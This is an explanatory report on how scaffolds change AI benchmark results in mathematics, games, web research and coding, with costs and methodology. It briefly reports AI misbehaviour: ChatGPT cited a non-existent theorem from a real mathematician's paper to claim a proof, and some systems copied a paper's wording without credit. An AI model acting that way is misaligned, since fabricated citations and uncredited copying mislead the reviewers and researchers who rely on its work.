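The UCLA scaffold passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own, but cost 41 times as much. On Problem 8, the referees asked for major revisions to the scaffold's answer and rejected ChatGPT's, but those verdicts were reversed on Problem 10. The Momus result is weak evidence about scaffolds in general, because Momus's developers found signs that timeouts had corrupted the run.

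### How ProofCouncil works

ProofCouncil is another loop of writing and review, with some extra sources of help. Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026), in *ProofCouncil*, describe the version that ran in June:

1. An author, GPT-5.5 Pro, writes a proof. It also keeps a file of research notes and a bibliography, and it can run code and search the web.
2. A critic, which is the same model with different instructions, reads all the files and reports errors, gaps and missing justifications.
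3. The author revises the proof. It can also put a question to a "council" of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which answer separately, or to a coding agent equipped with software for algebra.
4. The critic remembers earlier rounds, so it can follow what has changed. Every three rounds the scaffold wipes this memory to get a more independent opinion.
5. If the critic accepts the proof, a fresh critic checks it again. The scaffold treats the proof as solved only if this second critic also accepts it and the author has marked it as ready. Otherwise the loop continues until it runs out of rounds, money or time.

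On Problem 10, the critic with memory of earlier rounds accepted versions of the proof seven times. The fresh critic, which had no such memory, rejected every version. The referees agreed with the rejections and called for major revisions.

The critics also wrongly accepted one proof and wrongly rejected another. On Problem 8, they accepted a proof that the referees rejected for relying on a technical claim that the cited sources did not support. On Problem 3, the critic rejected the proof in every round, but ProofCouncil submitted it anyway and the referees passed it. A scaffold that released only proofs accepted by its critic would have solved one fewer problem.

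ProofCouncil passed two problems that ChatGPT failed, Problems 3 and 5. Problem 5 is to determine whether a heat equation with random noise can have more than one stable long-run distribution. ChatGPT's proof skipped the main difficulty by citing a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere". Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have had trouble finding this error. ProofCouncil's proof used a different approach from the human solution and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

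Most of ProofCouncil's cost came from problems it failed to solve. Running it cost $215 on the four problems that both systems passed, $1,025 on the two that only ProofCouncil passed, and $1,945 on the three it failed. ChatGPT cost about $12 per problem throughout.

Before the competition, Schmitt and colleagues had also tried the system on 30 open problems from other mathematicians, most of them at ETH Zurich. Of the 21 outputs the mathematicians reviewed, five were complete solutions and two more looked promising. Another two solved an easier problem than the one intended. The critic is unlikely to catch that mistake, because it reads the question the same way as the author. Nobody ran GPT-5.5 Pro alone on these problems, so these results don't measure how much the scaffold added.

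### Six, seven, four or five?

Published counts of the problems solved in the June batch differ. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved six, while Howlett reports that it solved "six or seven" and ChatGPT "four to five". In October, First Proof announced that ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model had each solved two more problems than before, for totals of nine and seven, which implies earlier scores of seven and five.

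Most of the disagreement comes from how to count ProofCouncil's missing answer to Problem 6. Errors in OpenAI's API kept it from submitting anything, while ChatGPT's answer was essentially flawless. ProofCouncil had done at least as well as ChatGPT on every other problem, so Abouzaid and colleagues think it would plausibly have passed this one too.

| Treatment of Problem 6 | ProofCouncil | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
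|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil failed | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Left out for both | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| ProofCouncil would have passed | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Schmitt and colleagues leave the problem out. Another reason for the ranges, according to Howlett, is that some answers fell close to the line between minor and major revisions. Castelvecchi also ranks UCLA above OpenAI, although the organisers gave them five passes each.

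The scaffold raised the number of problems solved by one, and probably would have raised it by two without the API errors. The gain of two is a better guide to what the model can do, but the gain of one is more useful to someone deciding whether to use the system, since scaffolds that make thousands of calls are more exposed to such errors.

### The October batch

The third batch used newer models and allowed negative scores. Referees scored each answer from −1 to 1, and an answer counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5. A system that submitted nothing scored zero. The models below come from First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), and the scores for all five systems come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

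| System | Models | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, asked directly | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra (ordinary and Pro versions), Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models | 9 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra cost $36 for all ten problems. ProofCouncil cost $1,888 and solved two more problems, at an added cost of about $926 each. It solved three problems that GPT-6 Astra missed, but failed one, on geodesic boundaries, that GPT-6 Astra solved with an average score of 0.67. Between them they solved all ten. With one attempt per system and only ten problems, luck could account for a difference of this size.

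ProofCouncil also improved the citations. Referees judged them adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and in seven of ProofCouncil's. In research, a correct proof that copies someone's method without credit is still a problem. In June, several systems had solved Problem 2 by adapting a recent paper by the mathematician who posed the problem, and some reused the paper's wording and labels without citing it.

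A scaffold can get less out of a model than a good direct query does. MerLean, a scaffold from another academic team, used GPT-6 Astra as one of its two models but solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone. The reason is unclear. First Proof lists no reasoning effort for MerLean, whereas the direct query used the maximum, and MerLean's other model, GPT-6.1 Sol, may have done some of the work.

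Anthropic supplied Siege as a "skill", a package of instructions for Claude to follow. With Siege, Claude Opus 5.5 left five of the ten problems unanswered and got three of the other five right, for a solve rate of 30% and a precision of 60%. GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and got seven right, so both of its figures were 70%. Abstaining may have spared Claude some negative marks, but the answers it gave were still right less often than Astra's. First Proof didn't test Claude Opus 5.5 without Siege, so the scaffold's effect is unknown.

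Humanize, which used Kimi K3, was the first entrant in First Proof to use an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. It cost about $2,000, slightly more than ProofCouncil, and every answer contained major errors. The reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. The large budget did not make up for the weaker model, though a different scaffold might have got better results from Kimi K3.

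### What was behind ProofCouncil's gain?

Other models contributed ideas to ProofCouncil, so its lead over a direct query is not purely the effect of wrapping one model in a scaffold. In June, the council made useful suggestions on Problems 3 and 5, the two that ProofCouncil gained over the direct query. On Problem 3, Claude Opus suggested a correct direction to the author. In October, ProofCouncil also used GPT-6 Astra Pro, which First Proof did not test on its own.

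Some evidence suggests that a scaffold can do as well with one model as with several. Jiang and colleagues ran their own scaffold, Ansatz, on the October problems after the official test, using only GPT-6 Astra and no web search. They report that it solved the same nine problems as ProofCouncil. However, GPT-6 Astra judged those proofs itself, and no expert has graded them. A second language model compared the results with the published answers but did not check the proofs. One of the nine also took longer than the original time limit. If experts confirmed the proofs, that would show that the extra models were not essential.

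The way the organisers chose the June problems may have widened the gap. They first tested every candidate problem on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at high effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. They could not include ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because OpenAI did not offer it with a guarantee that no data would be kept. None of the tested models solved any of the ten problems in the final set. Because some of those models are closely related to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the screened set left a scaffold more room to improve on it than an unscreened set would have. The effect was probably modest, since the organisers discarded only two problems at this stage and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro still solved half of the final set.

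That result also shows how much the choice of default matters. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort solved none of the ten problems within half an hour, and the Pro version solved five. Someone who took GPT-5.5 at its highest effort as OpenAI's default would have concluded that ProofCouncil raised the score from zero to six, rather than from five to six.

The "default" in these tests was also better than what most users get. The June prompt for ChatGPT included instructions to use careful lemmas and "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". Both OpenAI models ran at their highest reasoning effort, and GPT-6 Astra could search the web. A user who asked the same question in a chat window at ordinary settings would probably have got a worse answer, so the gap between everyday use and ProofCouncil may be larger than two problems.

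### Grading without a formal check

Human referees, rather than a proof checker, decided all these scores. Some problems could only be graded this way. Problem 3 in June asks for which probabilities p a weighted sum of biased coin flips has at least a p chance of reaching its average. The mathematicians who set it have only a partial answer, for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspect the inequality holds for p up to 1/3, but think proving this may be as hard as settling a conjecture that is almost 40 years old.

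ProofCouncil proved the inequality for p = 1/k for every positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It missed the link to the old conjecture, which would have given it the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. The referees still recommended minor revisions, because its results were correct and partly new. A program could have checked a formal version of each claim, but not whether the claims together answered the question well enough.

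Referees also had to use judgement to decide whether an answer passed or failed. They could recommend minor revisions to a proof with a real gap only if they were confident that a specialist could fix it without further review. Two or three experts applied that test to each answer, and they can miss errors that Lean would catch. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Harvard FAS that a main finding of the June round was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

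Referees can also be harder to fool than an automatic judge. In June, ChatGPT claimed to prove Problem 4 by quoting a theorem that was essentially the problem itself and attributing it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem, and all three referees noticed.

### A large gap without a verifier

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. A program scores players on whether they finish and how few actions they need.

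ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two scaffolds. The standard one works the same way for every company's models and carries only the model's own notes from one turn to the next. The other, called Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long, a step known as compaction.

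| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

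The best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, though the two scores come from different effort settings. When the setting is the same, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and more than 80 at low effort.

The standard scaffold probably made the model lose work it had already done and repeat it, since Provider Adapter changed only what the model could remember. Provider Adapter added no verifier and cost less at every setting, so neither checking nor extra spending can explain the difference. On the games that both scaffolds solved, it used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times as fast. However, ARC Prize did not test the two changes, kept reasoning and compaction, separately.

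ARC Prize found GPT-6 Astra's notes unusually precise, with a shorthand the model had invented for recording positions, rules and plans. The notes were still a poor substitute for the reasoning behind them. In theorem proving, by contrast, Requena and colleagues had found that short notes worked better than the full text of the last five attempts, but those attempts were finished proofs, not the model's hidden reasoning.

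The effort setting strongly affected scores with the standard scaffold but barely affected them with Provider Adapter. With the standard scaffold, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and more effort usually lowered the cost. With Provider Adapter, the model scored 96.7% even with reasoning turned off. The model mainly needed access to its earlier turns, but an evaluator who varied only the effort would have thought it needed long reasoning on each turn.

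The newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard scaffold and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The gap between the best scores on the two scaffolds fell from 37 points to 30. Since the adapted score had almost no room to rise, the smaller gap doesn't show that the newer model depends less on its scaffold.

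"Standard" here means that every company's model uses the same interface, not that customers get this setup by default. A programmer who follows OpenAI's own approach to long tasks would have a setup closer to the Provider Adapter. The score on this benchmark is lower because the evaluator chose to leave out features that OpenAI provides.

### What users get and what is possible

Someone choosing a product needs the default score. ProofCouncil averaged $189 per mathematics problem in October, and few people will spend that much when a direct query costs $3.60 and usually works. First Proof raises the concern that the cost of the better systems could become a barrier to basic research. A default score also includes failures that best-case scores tend to exclude, such as API errors, badly formatted answers and timeouts.

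A low score at default settings does not show that a model cannot do something. An evaluator who saw only GPT-6 Astra's default score of 17.5% at low effort might have concluded that it was bad at learning unfamiliar games, but keeping its reasoning raised the score to 98.0% at the same effort. Such a mistake is serious if the ability is dangerous, because a determined user will not stick to the default settings. METR advises testing models with the best available scaffold and tools to avoid this mistake.

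A failure can also come from the test's rules. DeepSeek V4 solved only 16% of ProofBench because it usually ran out of turns before submitting a proof, and Vals AI found that many other models did the same. How a model divides its turns between searching the library and running code barely predicts whether it will finish. DeepSeek's score fairly measures its performance in that scaffold, but it is a poor estimate of how many of the theorems the model could prove with a better way of deciding when to stop.

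Best-case scores have a weakness too, because the more a scaffold contributes, the less the score reflects the model's own ability. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For one maze game with guards and moving patrols, the model wrote separate programs to navigate, fight and predict the patrols' movements, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. The people who set the human baseline had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

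The tools should count in an estimate of what someone could achieve with GPT-6 Astra, but not in a comparison with those human players. In either case, it would be unfair to give the scaffold information that a real user would lack, such as the stored answers that some early self-correction experiments used to decide when to stop.

The First Proof scores also understate what AI could do at the time, because the rules allow only publicly available models. Castelvecchi reports that in June this excluded Google's Aletheia, a system built for mathematics, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. According to Howlett, companies' internal systems did far better than their public models in the trial round in February, though that round had no controls on human help.

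The default keeps changing as companies release stronger models and build more of the scaffold into their products. In June, ProofCouncil passed six problems for $3,186. In October, a direct query to GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36, but on a different set of problems, which may have differed in difficulty.

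## Does the design of the scaffold matter, or only the extra computation?

The scaffold's design and the extra computation both matter, but most comparisons don't separate them, because a scaffold usually makes many more model calls than the direct query it is compared with. In October, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than a direct query to GPT-6 Astra, but cost 52 times as much. Its loop of writing and review may explain the two extra solutions, or GPT-6 Astra might have found them too with 52 times the budget. An experimenter has to give the base model the same budget, as repeated attempts or longer reasoning, to separate these explanations.

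### How a gain can vanish

Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems with answers that a program can check. A model always solves 20 of them, has a one-in-four chance of solving each of another 40, and never solves the last 40. A scaffold prompts the same model to draft, review and revise its answers.

| System | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One direct attempt | 10,000 | 30 |
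| The scaffold | 40,000 | 47 |
| Four direct attempts, with the program choosing | 40,000 | 47 |

Four independent attempts solve 68% of the middle group, or 27 problems, which brings the total to 47. The scaffold also solves 47, so revising gained no more problems than starting again would have. If the scaffold had solved 60, the larger budget would have explained only 17 of its 30 extra problems. Successes among the last 40 would be the best evidence that the design matters, since repeated attempts never solve those.

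The direct attempts need the same checker as the scaffold. Otherwise, a gain that any system could get from a checker would look like an effect of the scaffold's design.

*Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar real case. A language model rewrote constraint models, the formal problem descriptions that a solver program works from. One rewrite beat the original on 64 of 150 test instances, and the best of five independent rewrites beat it on 101. An agent that had the same validation and selection tools, but also diagnosed and repaired its own rewrites, averaged 103, so almost all of the gain came from having several candidates to choose from.

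Having a model repair a failed proof sometimes works much better than having it start again, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote Lean proofs for LEAP's benchmark. Requena and colleagues found the same on their 100 Putnam problems. Four Claude and Gemini models each proved only about 5% of the problems in 20 independent attempts, and further attempts added little. All four did much better when they could repeatedly revise their proofs using Lean's error messages.

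### What counts as an equal budget

Two methods can make the same number of attempts but use very different amounts of computation. The scaffold in *SimAuthor* (2026), which writes scientific simulators, includes the current program, feedback and notes in every prompt. Its 100 attempts used about as many tokens as 380 independent ones, so a fair control needs about 380 independent attempts.

Runs that use the same number of tokens may also differ in cost. Most of those extra tokens were input, which providers sell for less than output, and they discount input further if they have recently processed the same text. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) report that one company charged 29% of its normal input price for recently processed text and another charged 3%.

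The control also has to use its token budget sensibly. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) compared a group of agents with a single agent on 40 tax cases. To match the budgets, the experimenters gave the single agent a longer prompt with worked examples. This barely helped, and the single agent scored 6.5 points lower than the group. The result was inconclusive by the rule they had set in advance. Even a clear result would not have shown whether the single agent would have done better by using the extra tokens for several attempts.

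Longer reasoning can be a better use of a budget than more rounds. Requena and colleagues raised Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning limit from 10,000 to 32,000 tokens per call. This improved its results as much as doubling the number of rounds, at a much lower cost.

Two scaffolds can also get very different results from the same budget. With up to a million tokens per problem, Requena and colleagues' simple loop proved about 40% of PutnamBench, while the more elaborate Hilbert proved about 15%. Hilbert reached 55.9% to the simple loop's 54.7%, but its limit was about 450 times as high. The two scaffolds used different models, so the scaffold may not explain the whole difference.

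*Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives cleaner evidence that design matters. Its scaffold uses failed Lean attempts to estimate the cost of another try and its chance of success, then either continues with the current lemma or divides the theorem differently. On part of PutnamBench, this cut costs by 28.2% compared with a fixed schedule while preserving performance.

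### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The largest collection of comparisons covers more general tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 rollouts on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, with the cost of each run. The post *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version of this data, with 18 models. On some benchmarks, a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of a general-purpose one at about a hundredth of the cost. The best results for each scaffold may come from different models, so the models may account for part of that difference.

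Gundlach and colleagues also asked whether scaffolds or models explain more of the variation in accuracy. They began with this regression:

ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) = constant + b × log(price) + benchmark effect

The transformation on the left gives more weight to gains near the top of the scale, so a rise from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as one from 50% to 51%. Price and benchmark together accounted for about half of the variation, after correction for the number of variables (adjusted R² = 0.519). Gundlach and colleagues then added either an effect for each model or an effect for each scaffold, and the scaffold effects raised the adjusted R² more.

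This does not establish that scaffolds matter more than models in general. Most of the specialised scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so each scaffold's effect is fitted to that benchmark alone, while each model gets a single average effect across all of them, even if it is good at coding and bad at browsing. Price also accounts for some of the difference between models, because better models tend to cost more. Finally, the usual baseline was a single general-purpose scaffold, and Gundlach and colleagues note that a weaker baseline would have made the specialised ones look better.

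In Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard comparisons on two benchmarks, specialised scaffolds were more accurate than the general-purpose one in 20 of 24 cases, but they also cost more in 20 of 24. Extra computation alone doesn't reliably improve accuracy, though. Higher reasoning effort left accuracy the same or lowered it in 21 of 36 tests.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

GAIA is a set of questions that call for web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. A program compares the short final answers with stored ones. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered his hypotheses in advance, then tested five models in three scaffolds:

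- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which the same model plans, acts and judges the result, and can send the work back.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without tools and a fresh call carries it out.

The table gives accuracy on the 86 harder questions, with three attempts at each. Technical errors count as wrong in the first three columns. The last column gives the gap between the best and worst scaffolds after excluding runs affected by one recurring API error.

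| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap without the API error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 points |

Opus had the largest gap, 28 points, but only 14 if the runs with the API error count as wrong. The error tended to occur after the software had removed earlier web links from a long conversation. The questions in those runs were probably harder than average, so 28 points is probably too high.

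Extra computation cannot explain these gaps, because ReAct used the most and usually scored worst. On the harder questions it averaged 22 tool calls and 4,800 tokens of output, compared with 6.4 calls and 2,900 tokens for planner-then-executor.

Different tools may explain much of the difference between ReAct and the other two scaffolds. ReAct had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor had identical tools, and Opus's scores with them differed by only 1.3 points without the API error. But Haiku scored 26 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater, and Gemini scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor, so design clearly mattered for those two models. Starace also turned reasoning off for every model, which may have made a separate planning step more useful than usual.

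### Coding agents

Accuracy varied less in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. Vats and Golev tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, and each pairing of model and scaffold attempted each task once.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task (Qwen, MiniMax) |
|---|---|---|---|
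| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000, 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000, 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000, 1,547,000 |

The largest difference in accuracy, 8 points, amounts to four tasks, and the others were well within the margin of error. Tokens per solved task differed about 40-fold, but some of that gap may come from how the scaffolds count tokens. Goose's totals imply fewer than 800 tokens per turn, very few for a scaffold that loads a list of the project's files, so its counter may have missed input that Goose sent repeatedly. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as a likely contributor to the gap.

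The scaffolds also failed in different ways. OpenHands-SDK finished with a plausible but wrong solution 14 times across both models, while Vats and Golev recorded no such failures for the other two scaffolds. OpenCode more often ran out of time. Two scaffolds with the same solve rate can therefore differ in precision.

Liu and Han tested whether such differences were larger than chance would produce by running seven models in three coding scaffolds and repeating many runs unchanged. On 45 hard software bugs, a typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. On a set of 445 bugs, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between scaffolds.

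Cost differences were smaller than in Vats and Golev's study. For one model, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, while for others the difference was under 10%. The extra cost came from longer standing instructions, more stored history, or more steps. In an extreme case from *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), the same model completed the same task with 17,000 tokens in one scaffold and 2.4 million in another.

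A strict token budget can create a gap in accuracy between scaffolds that otherwise score about the same. In Liu and Han's tests, one model passed about 83% of the larger set in each of the three scaffolds. When they went back over the finished runs and counted any that used more than about 7,900 output tokens as a failure, the scores fell to 53.5%, 49.2% and 33.7%. The agents had not been given this limit and might have worked differently if they had.

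### What carries over to mathematics

Programs score all these tasks, but most of the tasks are not mathematics. A GAIA agent can't compare its answer with the stored one before submitting it, and a coding agent's own tests may miss what the benchmark's tests catch. A Lean scaffold, however, can check a proof against the same rules that will decide its score. A small difference between coding scaffolds therefore doesn't show that Lean feedback or dividing a theorem into lemmas has little effect.

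The coding comparisons also don't test the base model without a scaffold. All three of Liu and Han's scaffolds let the model run commands, read the results and try again, and the simplest did about as well on average as the two full products. This suggests that a basic loop may provide most of the benefit in coding, and Requena and colleagues' results suggest the same for Lean. LEAP's much larger gain on olympiad problems may be an exception.

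The warning about cost should apply more easily to theorem proving, because a scaffold that resends long histories will waste tokens there for the same reason it does in coding.

### Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

Starace had predicted that the choice of scaffold would affect stronger models less. On the easier GAIA questions, the gaps without the API error shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap, so he rejected the prediction. But his conclusion depends heavily on ReAct. Between the two scaffolds with identical tools, the gap on the harder questions was 26 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus, in line with the prediction.

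Other evidence suggests that strong models are less sensitive to the scaffold's design. Claude Opus 5.5 fixed between 36 and 38 of Liu and Han's 45 hard bugs in every scaffold. Claude Opus 5 fixed 34 in a year-old version of Claude Code, compared with 35 or 36 in the current one, at less than half the cost. In mathematics, the newest models solved all of ProofBench in a plain loop.

Requena and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Lean, where stronger models gained more from the loop. In 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed attempts, 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's and 0.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's, the first error was an attempt to load a file that Lean couldn't find. A model that keeps making such basic mistakes has fewer rounds left to work on the proof.

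These findings are consistent with a scaffold helping most on problems just beyond what the model can do in one attempt. It would help less if the model were too weak to use the feedback or strong enough not to need it. Gains must then shrink on any fixed benchmark as scores approach 100%, but they can reappear on harder problems. For example, ProofCouncil's small lead over a direct query was no smaller in October, with new models and new problems, than it was in June.

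### Does a scaffold tuned to one model help another?

A scaffold that works well for one model can work poorly for another. On Liu and Han's larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. On the hard bugs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in the simplest scaffold. A limit on reply length probably explains part of Qwen's lower score. OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue when a reply hit the limit, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. Raising the limit increased successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146, though this gain could be due to chance.

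Kapoor and colleagues saw a similar split in web browsing, where Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI models with another. Such effects can change how models rank on a leaderboard. On GAIA, Gundlach and colleagues calculated only a 58% chance that two models would keep the same order if the scaffold changed.

Companies could gain an advantage by training a model inside their own scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this may explain why Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on a benchmark that tests reproducing scientific papers. Liu and Han found little sign of such an advantage in bug fixing. Claude Code gave Opus 5.5 a lead of about 2 points on the larger set, which could be chance, and none on the hard bugs. A DeepSeek model also did no better in DeepSeek's own scaffold than in the other three scaffolds.

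The benefit of longer reasoning can depend on the scaffold. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score on the hard bugs fell by 11 points in the simplest scaffold but did not measurably change in Claude Code or OpenCode.

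## How should the results of a model with a scaffold be measured?

To measure a model fairly, an evaluator has to fix and publish everything around it. The benchmark FrontierMath Erdős comes close to this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built it with the mathematician Thomas Bloom and reported the first results in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Five models each made one attempt at each of 68 open problems stated in Lean, using the same published scaffold, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). The other four, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 from Anthropic, solved none.

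### What announcements leave out

Most earlier evidence that AI could solve open problems came from announcements of individual successes. Adamczewski and Bloom repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint, from a 2026 lecture, that such announcements tend to leave out the failures, the cost, the amount of human help, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. They add that nobody had systematically compared different models on the same problems.

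Readers can calculate a success rate only if they know about the failures too. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release gave results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model had tried, or 9%. OpenAI claimed full solutions to only 63% of the 372, which lowers the rate to about 6%. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%. FrontierMath Erdős fixes its list of problems in advance and counts every one, so its success rate includes the failures.

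Costs are hard to determine even when a company gives some information. OpenAI said the average result took three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, which Leech and colleagues could convert only to a range of $100 to $1,000. Adamczewski and Bloom also had to estimate costs, because OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra. Their scaffold used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high, so attempts that stopped at the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572.

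Recalculating every cost disqualified one solution. It answered what is probably Erdős's oldest open problem, from 1931, about sets of n whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős asked whether the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that it need not be, but at a cost of $405. The correction is imperfect because the model could check its remaining budget, which showed about $140 left when it had really spent $300. It might have worked differently if it had been shown the true figure. The reported cost of the whole run, roughly $20,000, also matches the intended limit, but at the actual prices it would have been about $37,000.

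Readers of most announcements also can't tell how much people helped the model, which matters because a skilled mathematician can steer it towards a promising idea. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October results. In FrontierMath Erdős, people chose the problems and checked the Lean statements, but nobody guided the models during the attempts.

Outsiders also could not compare OpenAI's October results with those of other models, because OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October results to an internal model. The Erdős benchmark, by contrast, gave all five models the same problems, tools and nominal budget.

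### What a fixed scaffold measures

The scaffold for FrontierMath Erdős gives the model a command line, Lean with mathlib, algebra software and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. The model can keep notes and hand parts of the work to subagents, but it has no internet access. Its score is the share of FrontierMath Erdős problems that it can settle in Lean with this scaffold and a budget of $300 per problem.

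Testing every model in the same scaffold makes for a fair comparison under one set of conditions, but some models might do better under others. Adamczewski and Bloom cite some reassuring evidence from OEIS Open, a benchmark of conjectures about integer sequences. Neither access to a collection of papers nor more elaborate agent software improved accuracy over a basic loop with few tools. The result may not carry over to harder problems, and it doesn't rule out gains from a very different design. Reporting scores in both a standard scaffold and one suited to the model, as ARC Prize does, would show how much of a low score is due to the scaffold.

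Requiring a Lean proof also lowers the score. When an OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture, another Erdős problem, its ordinary-language proof took 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep result that mathlib lacked. A model could find a correct argument for one of the 68 problems and run out of money while formalising it. A model would also get no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous unsolved problem, although mathematicians would value that. The 3% is therefore a poor estimate of what share of the problems GPT-6 Astra could solve in ordinary language.

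### When solutions become public

A test is contaminated if its answers were in the model's training data. Open problems avoid the simplest form of contamination because they have no published solution to memorise. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page lists June 2026 as the latest published training cutoff of any model tested by 29 October, and all 68 problems were still open in August.

This protection does not last. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's release, and later models may learn those solutions in training. Epoch AI plans to remove problems solved before a model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

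The comparison would then be fair but much less informative. The 17 solved problems include both problems that counted towards GPT-6 Astra's score, so all five original models would score zero on the remaining 51. Those 51 are also likely to be harder than average. Failures on the removed problems can still be informative, because contamination cannot explain why a later model fails a problem that an earlier one solved.

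Testing a model on open problems does not remove every kind of contamination, since the model may still solve one by recombining published techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range from copying a known solution to legitimate research.

### Seven out of ten

Even a perfectly clean test may be too small to separate two systems. In First Proof's October batch, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten problems and ProofCouncil, a scaffold using the same model, solved nine. If the ten problems are a random sample of similar ones, a confidence interval gives a range of plausible solve rates on the whole population. The Wilson interval is a common choice for small samples. For n problems and an observed solve rate q, its two ends are

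(q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval.

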